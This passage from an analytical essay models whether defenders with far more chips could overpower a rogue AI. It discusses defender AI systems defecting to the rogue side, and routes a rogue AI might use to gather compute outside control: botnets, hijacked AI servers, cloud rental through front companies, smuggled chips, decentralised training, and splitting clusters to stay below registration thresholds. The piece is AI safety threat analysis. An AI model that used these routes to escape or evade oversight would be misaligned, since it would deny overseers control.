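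China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips in the next few years. Epoch AI identifies fast memory as Huawei's main constraint for now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Imports could narrow the gap sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this would be 3 million H100e. Chinese companies had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

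Whether China joins the defence makes little difference to the break-even condition. Losing its 10% of the chips would lower the advantage in the running example from 4 to about 3.8, whereas losing the American 72% would lower it to about 2.1. National borders matter more for their effect on the defenders' handicap. If a rogue system were running at Horinger, Chinese authorities could order Huawei to shut it down, while American companies with many times more chips would have no lawful way to do so.

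### Control and the trusted share

Software controls what chips do, so if a company's own model goes rogue, the chips running it add to the rogue system's compute until the company notices and stops it. If OpenAI's models turned against it and kept control of all 1.74 million H100e that the company uses, everyone else would have about 8 times as much compute as the rogue system, rather than 1,600 times. They would have to redirect 12% of their chips to match it.

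The same problem can arise among the defenders' own systems. In the running example, defenders redirect 160,000 H100e. With t = 0.5, only 80,000 of those run systems that do what their owners intend. If the other half do nothing useful, the defenders have 8 times as much computing power as the rogue system, and their advantage falls from 4 to about 2.8. But if the other half join the rogue system, it has 90,000 H100e against the defenders' 80,000. The defenders' advantage is then about 0.94, so they lose even if rules and delays don't hinder them.

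Redirecting more of the fleet doesn't solve this, since it also gives the rogue system more potential recruits. When untrustworthy systems defect, the ratio of defending to hostile compute is

t × m × R / (1 + (1 − t) × m × R)

As m × R grows, this ratio approaches t / (1 − t), which doesn't depend on the number of chips. With t = 0.9, it can never exceed 9, however large the legitimate fleet is. The table shows the largest handicap that defenders could offset with β = 0.5 and equally good models:

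| Trusted share | 1% of fleet redirected, untrustworthy systems idle | 1% redirected, untrustworthy systems defect | Whole fleet redirected, untrustworthy systems defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If every AI system is trustworthy, using the whole fleet instead of 1% of it makes the defenders' advantage ten times larger. If a tenth of the systems defect, the same increase raises the advantage only from 2.4 to 3. To overcome a twofold handicap, defenders need more than 85% of the systems to be trustworthy if they redirect 1% of the fleet, and a little over 80% if they redirect all of it. Past a certain point, they would gain more from checking their AI systems than from adding chips.

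The same average value of t can describe very different situations. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy is untrustworthy, the others probably are too. If the defenders run a single model everywhere, and it has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, they will have either their full fourfold advantage or no defence. If they divide the chips equally among five models, each with an independent 50% chance, the probability that all five are untrustworthy is about 3%. Real models are less independent, because developers use similar training methods and data. The defenders could also do better by testing the models beforehand and leaving out any that looked suspicious.

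Complete defection is the worst case, because when a model turns against its owner, the chips stay in a building that the owner or its cloud provider can enter. People there can stop the model if they know what it is doing. METR thought that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. Suppose that half of the 160,000 redirected H100e run untrustworthy systems, and their owners catch and switch off nine tenths of those. The rogue system then gains 8,000 H100e instead of 80,000, and the defenders' advantage is about 2.1 rather than 0.94.

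## Computing power a rogue AI could use outside sanctioned control

The running example assumes that the rogue system has 10,000 H100e. An AI that had escaped its developer's servers would have to get them from people who own, rent out or sell the machines. There are many computers outside the large companies' data centres, but most run large language models badly, and those that run them well are expensive or already in use.

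### Household devices

A botnet is a network of machines that somebody controls without their owners' permission, and the biggest contain millions of devices. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) counted more than 10 million devices in what it called the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reported in March 2026 that four other botnets contained over three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and routers. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (November 2026) reported the disruption of another botnet, which spanned more than 200 countries.

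Each of these devices has very little computing power. Suppose a cheap TV box performs 100 billion operations per second. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion in 8-bit arithmetic, or 20,000 times as many. At that ratio, 10 million boxes would add up to 500 H100e.

Headline counts also include machines that went offline long ago. Sality, a botnet dating from 2003 or earlier, had up to a million computers at its peak, and investigators linked 11 million internet addresses to it over its life, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). But Martin's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike cut off just over 15,000 computers when the authorities broke up the botnet in August 2026.

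Home computers with graphics processors are more useful than TV boxes. If each has 1% of an H100's peak speed, a million of them have a combined peak speed of 10,000 H100e, the same as the rogue system in the running example. In practice they would provide far less usable computing power, for three reasons.

The first problem is memory. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), so if every computer can spare 8 gigabytes, a single copy needs 125 of them. The second problem is bandwidth and delay, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all 125 computers before the next can start. If each hop over the internet takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes almost four seconds, while a model in a data centre typically writes dozens of tokens per second. The computers could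 make up some of the lost output by working on many texts at once, but each text would still take hours.

People also switch off their computers, and a copy of the model stalls if any of its 125 machines goes offline. If each machine has a 99% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 125 do is only 28%. Keeping spares would help but use up more machines.

Suppose that owners leave their computers on a third of the time, that their own programs leave a quarter of the capacity free, and that splitting the model wastes four fifths of the remainder. The million computers then provide about 170 H100e instead of 10,000. All three fractions are guesses, but only very optimistic ones would bring the total back to several thousand.

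A rogue system could avoid splitting the model by running a smaller one. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) increasingly run on consumer hardware. Puri also simulated the computing needs of disinformation, voice-cloning and similar campaigns, and concluded that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. A large botnet might therefore be good enough for fraud or propaganda but nearly useless for running a frontier model.

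### What Folding@home could do

Folding@home shows that people's home computers can together do an enormous amount of work. Volunteers run its simulations of how proteins move, which help researchers look for drugs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the project peaked in 2020 at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined.

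Totals like this depend heavily on which H100 speed is used to convert them to H100e. Folding@home had about 1,200 H100e based on the H100's 8-bit speed, but the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s based on its 32-bit speed, which is closer to what protein simulations need.

The project could use all those computers because its work came in independent pieces. A volunteer's computer downloaded a short stretch of simulation, worked on it alone for hours or days, and sent back the result. If no result came back, the project sent the same piece to somebody else. Researchers then combined thousands of short simulations to work out how the protein behaves.

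The work of a large language model doesn't divide up like this. Each token depends on the ones before it and on every layer of the model, and in training each update builds on the previous one. Separate conversations are independent, but each needs a machine, or group of machines, that can hold the whole model. Folding@home is therefore a good precedent for running many small models, but not for running a single large one.

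### Hijacked servers and gaming cards

Criminals have long used other people's computers for calculation. *SoK* (2021), a research survey, defines cryptojacking as using a victim's computing power without consent to mine cryptocurrency, and mentions cases on government and military servers. Mining consists of a huge number of independent guesses, so, like protein simulation, it works well on scattered machines.

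CoinDesk's *Botnet Infects Half a Million Servers to Mine Thousands of Monero* (2018) described a network of more than half a million machines that had mined up to $3.6 million worth of the cryptocurrency Monero. CoinDesk's *Crypto Mining Malware Has Netted Nearly 5% of All Monero, Says Research* (2019) reported that hackers had mined at least 4.32% of all the Monero in circulation, worth nearly $40 million. Researchers can rarely measure the illicit share of a worldwide computing activity in this way. The same share of 16 million H100e would be about 690,000. But Monero's designers wanted people to be able to mine it on ordinary processors, which are everywhere, whereas most AI chips are in the data centres of a few companies that would notice if thousands of them stopped doing paid work.

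Recent operations look smaller. The Hacker News reported in an October 2026 headline that one mining botnet had more than 3,400 servers. If each had contained eight H100s, the botnet would have had 27,000 H100e, but most servers contain no AI chips. SecurityBrief US's *Akamai tool disrupts cryptominer botnets, cutting USD $38K* is about an operation that had run for six years. At current prices, the $38,000 in the title would rent 10,000 H100s for less than two hours.

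Servers used for AI are a more worrying target. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, the security company Oligo reports finding more than 200,000 servers exposed to the internet that run Ray, a program for spreading AI work over many machines. Some were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, though others were decoys. If 1% of the servers were open to hijacking and had eight H100s each, they would amount to 16,000 H100e. Nobody has published the real percentage or the mix of chips, so this figure shows only that the pool might be large enough to matter.

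Gaming cards are reasonably fast but have little memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so about 30,000 of them would match the peak speed of 10,000 H100e. But each has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and lacks the fast links that let H100s work as one machine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that monitoring would become much harder and much more invasive if people learned to pool such cards for large training runs. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone assembling a large number of them.

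### Rented servers

The best hardware outside the big developers' own fleets can be rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 article, estimates that about 9 million H100e are available for customers to rent commercially. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025, removes sales to China and to companies without a cloud business, which leaves about 16 million, and then subtracts what leading AI developers have reserved.

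A rogue system with 10,000 H100e would need only about 0.1% of that. Rented chips also come with power, cooling, fast connections and someone to repair them, and some providers do little to check who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese customers use rented chips unless it requires providers to identify those customers. The government would have the same trouble with a rogue AI that rented through a front company.

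Money constrains a rogue AI more than identity checks do. At an assumed $2.50 per H100 per hour, 10,000 chips cost $600,000 a day, or about $219 million a year. The entire $40 million that hackers had made from mining Monero by early 2019 would have covered 67 days. The AI would have to keep earning or stealing $600,000 a day, and each payment would leave a record that could lead investigators to it. Small rentals are easy to get and overlook but provide little computing power, while large ones require contracts and attract the provider's attention, particularly when chips are scarce.

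### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has shown that a great many data-centre chips can change hands without the authorities' knowledge. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on two calculations. The first takes the almost 300,000 H100e described as diverted or missing in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. This adjustment is largely guesswork, since between 10% and 80% of diversion may come to light. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000.

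Independent evidence also suggests that restricted chips are reaching China. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it described the data as patchy. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities.

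However, Chinese companies and universities bought these chips to use them, so although the chips are hidden from American officials, they aren't available to a rogue AI. It would have to outbid the owners or steal from them. In one case that Epoch AI cites, a broker arranged an order of about 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost $500 million. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Most deals are much smaller, with one seller mentioning 200 to 300 chips at a time, so a buyer who wanted 10,000 would need dozens of deals and somewhere to run the chips.

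### Training on scattered machines

A rogue system might want to train a better model as well as run a finished one. Training has traditionally needed thousands of chips in one place because, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, the chips share their results several times per second. They process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the weights, and share it with all the other chips before starting the next batch.

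Training a large model over home internet connections would take far too long to be practical. Epoch AI considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, trained over connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Sharing a single update would take about eight days, and the training run needs about 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years.

Decentralised training gets around this by sharing updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result. This cuts communication 500-fold, reducing the 5,000 years to 10. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 cuts it by another factor of eight, to about 15 months. However, every group still has to hold the entire model, and no home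 computer could hold DeepSeek-V3. Some developers therefore split the model across machines, which then have to send data to each other at every step.

Averaging also wastes computation, because groups that train separately diverge. Going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continues, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

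Several organisations have trained models this way in public. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^22 operations to train. Its test results resembled those of a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion parameters that had used a similar amount of compute. The largest such runs up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, a leading model of that year. The newer Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the model's developers compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The network behind the model ran at about 9 × 10^17 operations per second in late 2025, roughly what 1,500 H100s achieve in a data centre running at 30% of their peak speed.

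Epoch AI finds that decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs fivefold. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. But Epoch doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips this decade, since companies that can afford a frontier run can also afford a data centre, which is more efficient. Based on comparisons with Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, it estimates that decentralised runs could grow by between 30 and 3,000 times.

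*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from one company linking several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates the latter with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Legitimate actors can therefore also spread training across sites, with far better equipment. They still face limits, because adding chips to a run increases the amount of data that has to move every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put the largest efficient three-month run with the technology of the time at about 2 × 10^28 operations, hundreds of times more than a rogue system with 10,000 H100e could manage.

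That system could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days if all its chips were in one data centre and ran at 30% of peak speed. If the chips were scattered over 1,250 places, it would get the equivalent of about 1.3 × 10^25, less than the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Better algorithms would make the new model much more capable than GPT-4, but the rogue system would probably do better to improve an existing model. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts, most of the work is generating those attempts, which scattered machines can do separately. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with help from more than 800 groups of chips.

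### How small a cluster monitors would have to notice

If 10,000 chips had to be in one place, governments could look for large buildings with large power bills. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The world has around 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a site of that size wouldn't stand out. They don't settle whether monitoring should start at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100 equivalents, because that depends on what the chips might be doing.

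One proposal for an international agreement would require owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (H100e). A rogue system that wanted to keep 10,000 H100e unregistered would then have to divide them among at least 625 sites. Rahman modelled a well-funded developer using unregistered sites linked by slow internet connections, and found that it could still train a model. A run of 10^25 operations cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. Efficiency fell with scale, and a run of 10^26 operations produced a model no better than one from a conventional run a fifth as large, mainly because small clusters don't have enough memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman recommends limits on memory as well as speed, together with chip tracking, financial investigations and protection for whistleblowers.

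Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model that needs 10,000 H100e today would need about 1,100 in two years. Once a dangerous model exists, monitors would have to look for clusters just large enough to run it, which may contain only a few chips. Barnett thinks this might prove "prohibitively difficult" and argues for preventing such models from being trained at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if decentralised training keeps improving, frontier training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

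Barnett, Rahman, Scher and Thiergart wrote these studies for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The studies assume an evader with the money and patience of a large company or a state, and a rogue AI starts with neither. But their point that a small untracked share can still be a large number of chips also applies to a rogue AI, since governments could track 99.9% of the world's chips and still miss 16,000 H100e.

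### Could a rogue system reach several percent?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much computing power a rogue AI could gain. Sceptics think it could never compete with well-resourced companies, let alone gain several percent of all chips. Running more machines requires more payments and electricity, and gives people more chances to notice. The number of legitimately controlled chips also keeps growing, so a rogue AI would have to expand its computing power about 2.6-fold a year just to keep its share.

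Others reply that it would be very hard to deny a rogue AI all computing power. Servers with eight chips are on sale or for rent in many countries, and some of those countries would be lax in enforcing new rules. A system that operated as hundreds of separate groups could lose many of them and keep running.

Both sides can be right, because surviving takes far fewer chips than competing. Sality lasted for more than two decades, but by the end it had only a small fraction of its former machines. The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would give a small rogue system time to catch up. The sceptics expect governments able to enforce a slowdown could also restrict the rogue system's access to chips. Their opponents think supervising a few large companies would be much easier than finding thousands of small clusters.

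The evidence about money and electricity favours the sceptics on size. Five percent of the running example's fleet would be 800,000 H100e, more than the median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It would draw nearly a gigawatt at Scher and Thiergart's rate, and renting it at $2.50 per H100 per hour would cost about $17.5 billion a year.

Nobody has measured how much computing power a rogue AI could gather, so the estimates below are judgements. The low estimate is somewhat smaller than the network that trained Covenant-72B, which had willing contributors. The middle estimate is the 10,000 H100e from the running example, which might come from a mixture of rented, bought and hijacked servers. The high estimate equals all the chips publicly alleged to have been smuggled to China, and would cost about $6.6 billion a year to rent. The last two columns apply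 the break-even condition, assuming β = 0.5, trustworthy defenders and equally good models on both sides.

| Estimate | Usable H100e | Share of 16 million | R | Largest handicap offset, 1% of fleet redirected | Largest handicap offset, 10% redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 0.006% | 16,000 | about 13 | 40 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 0.06% | 1,600 | 4 | about 13 |
| High | 300,000 | 1.9% | about 53 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

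In the high case, defenders who redirect 1% of the fleet have fewer chips than the rogue system and would lose even with no handicap. Redirecting the entire fleet would offset a handicap of only about 7. The estimates leave out two ways R could fall without smuggling or theft. A developer's own models might defect and keep control of its data centres, or a government might shelter the rogue system. If the rogue system had a site the size of Huawei's at Horinger, R would be about 200.

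## How much capability extra training compute buys

The break-even figures so far assume that both sides run equally good models. Legitimate actors could also use their chips to train better models, which would lower g, the rogue system's advantage in model quality per unit of compute. A hundredfold lead in training compute is a convenient example, because OpenAI would have one if it gave a little under 60% of its 1.74 million H100e to a single training run and the rogue system trained on all of its 10,000 H100e for the same time.

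Whether such a lead is negligible or enormous depends on how one measures capability.

### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. To see how well it predicts, they take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The result is the loss, and lower is better. Some loss always remains, because nobody could predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss L, falls as a power of training compute C:

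**L = A × C^(−α)**

Researchers find A and α by fitting the formula to many training runs. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published such scaling laws for language models in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" laws, which gave more weight to the amount of training data.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a Chinchilla-type fit with A = 1,070 and α = 0.155, which gives these values:

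| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Gain from the last hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 0.212 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

Each hundredfold increase in training compute divides the reducible loss by about 2.04, so it lowers the loss by about half as much as the previous increase did. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times the compute. With the exponent of 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2020 scaling laws, it would take about 190,000 times the compute.

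Halving a model's error rate takes the same factor of 90 in training compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider an answer T tokens long. If the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L), independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). When mistakes are rare, the error rate is therefore about L × T, so halving it for an answer of the same length requires halving L.

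### Whether small developers catch up

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets will approach the frontier. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. It therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader.

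The leader's advantage in loss is the difference between two falling curves. It starts at zero, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but its advantage in loss is less than half its peak.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, cheap-to-run models had rapidly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have stayed constant or grown. They doubt that their argument covers models that learn from their own attempts, because it relies on every model approaching the same limit in predicting human text. An opponent can also look for situations that a model handles badly, even if these are rare in ordinary text.

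The pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), are another reason for caution. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

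According to the overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 has a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The test data were a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Even so, models whose losses differ by only 0.15 can differ greatly in what they can do, so convergence in loss is weak evidence of convergence in ability.

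### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, therefore ask which measures of performance behave like loss. They imagine two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the developers on that measure always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

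Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers end up just below the same maximum. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires the measure to grow in a reasonably regular way.)

To see why the boundary lies at log log C, suppose that after t years the small developer has 10^t operations and the leader has 10^(2t). On a measure equal to log C, with logarithms to base 10, they score t and 2t, so the gap keeps growing. On a measure equal to log log C, they score log t and log t + log 2, so the gap stays at about 0.3. Any measure that grows more slowly than log log C lets the small developer catch up. But log log C rises only from 1 to 2 as compute goes from 10^10 to 10^100 operations, so very few useful measures without a ceiling could be meek.

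The effect of a hundredfold lead on four common measures shows how much the choice matters.

Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%. By the formula above, 100 times the compute would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 78%, or from 98% to 99%.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale with no ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. The index is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so a hundredfold lead in compute adds the same number of points to a weak model as to a strong one. According to Epoch AI, the best score has recently risen about 14 points a year. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, the frontier's effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, so a hundredfold lead equals 1.9 years of progress, or 26 points. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as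 *A Rosetta Stone* estimated, the same lead equals about 20 points. Both conversions are rough. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index almost doubled in 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, so the points don't all come from bigger training runs.

Elo ratings rank players of games such as chess, and a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the stronger player. Studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games found that Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, at a rate that depends on the game. If the odds of winning grow in proportion to compute, a player trained with 100 times as much compute as its opponent has an 800-point advantage and wins 99% of games. If the odds grow with the square root of compute, the same player has a 400-point advantage and wins 91%.

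**Task length**, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 in a row. With 100 times the compute, it would fail 0.49% of steps and have an even chance of completing 141, so its task length would double. METR's historical trend suggests a bigger effect, since task length has doubled about every seven months and 1.9 years of progress would multiply it by 9.5.

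| Measure | Less compute | 100 times more | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a hard benchmark | 60% | 78% | Yes |
| Accuracy on an easy benchmark | 98% | 99% | Yes |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 150 | 170–176 | No |
| Elo rating | 2,000 | 2,400–2,800 | No |
| Task length at 50% success | 1 hour | 2–9.5 hours | No |

The gap between two models looks smallest on tasks where the weaker one is already close to the maximum score. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two developers who are level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. One of them then triples its spending every year. After ten years, the paper's constants imply that the leader's model can do tasks that would take a person 14,000 hours, while the other developer's model can do tasks that would take 67 hours. On one-hour tasks, however, the two models succeed 99.97% and 97.4% of the time. Both pairs of numbers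 come from the same curve and are illustrations, not forecasts.

Neither pair is correct in general. A software engineer who checks an AI's work every hour would hardly notice the difference between the models, but it would matter a great deal to one who wants to hand over a year's work. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing measure has a scale that can be trusted to make each extra point mean the same increase in capability. If so, nobody can read the size of the defenders' lead from a chart without first saying what they need the AI to do.

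Winner-takes-all contests fit neither class, because the reward depends on the rivals' scores as well as one's own, so one developer's compute doesn't determine it. For example, if a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test, the leader gets the whole contract even if the test has a ceiling and the gap shrinks to a thousandth of a point. When luck also affects the result, the leader wins more often than its rivals but not every time, and win rates or Elo describe the contest better. A race between a defender and an attacker to find the same software flaw is a winner-takes-all contest, since being a day earlier may be enough to win.

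### The access effect and the performance effect

Training costs fall as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets better performance for the same money.

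Together, the two effects let a capability spread without necessarily ending the leader's advantage. A large developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. A few years later a small company can do the same, and later still an individual can, but by then the large developer has trained a better model. The leader loses its advantage if performance reaches a ceiling or if extra performance stops being useful. In zero-sum competition, by contrast, even a tiny advantage can bring large rewards, as it does for the fastest trader on a stock market.

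In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread the "critical period". If hardware improves 1.36-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, a hundredfold lead in compute makes this period about 3.4 years, which is how long a rogue system with a fixed budget needs to match what the leader can do today. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, it needs about 2.2 years.

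The period could be even shorter. The title of a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold each year, which would cut the period to about a year. A commenter objected that the estimate depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to match later with less compute, so catching up with an efficient developer should take longer.

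Large developers could use this period, and their better models, to build defences, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this won't work everywhere, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. They add that the lead could shrink if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability. A rogue system would not put safety first, so here the defenders' rules raise g as well as h.

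### Algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. An algorithm that halves this requirement helps a developer as much as having twice as many chips.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, then chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years and mattered more than growth in compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. A reply to that post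 suggests that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26.

*My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that algorithms probably account for 60% to 80% of AI progress overall, and more compute and data for the rest.

In the running example, the rogue system performs 5 × 10^25 operations per 100 days in a single data centre. At that rate, it could match the raw compute of most of the training runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models within seven months. It couldn't match the models themselves, because it would probably lack Anthropic's algorithms and data. Developers could have the hundredfold lead if they concentrated their chips on one run, but most apparently haven't needed to.

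Some algorithmic improvements also help more at large scale. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. A hobbyist would gain almost nothing from this method, but a rogue system that could manage 5 × 10^25 operations would get nearly the full benefit.

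### Whether secret algorithms are worth more than chips

Judging by the training runs developers actually carry out, their algorithms look like a bigger advantage than their extra compute. A run of 10^26 operations uses twice as much compute as the rogue system can muster in 100 days. If the developer's secret methods are one year ahead of published ones, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, those methods multiply the developer's twofold lead by six.

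Developers treat their methods as valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors.

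Algorithmic secrets are easier to lose than chips, though, because a few pages may be enough to describe an important training method. A rogue system that began as a developer's research assistant might already know the methods, having helped to invent them. In that case, the defenders would lose their algorithmic lead immediately and keep only their lead in chips.

The developer's secret algorithms also depend on its chips, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer with 174 times as many chips as the rogue system can test many more ideas. Even if all its current algorithms leaked, the rogue system would fall behind again as the developer discovered new ones, unless those leaked too. Chips are therefore the more durable asset, though secret algorithms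 probably account for more of the lead at any given moment.

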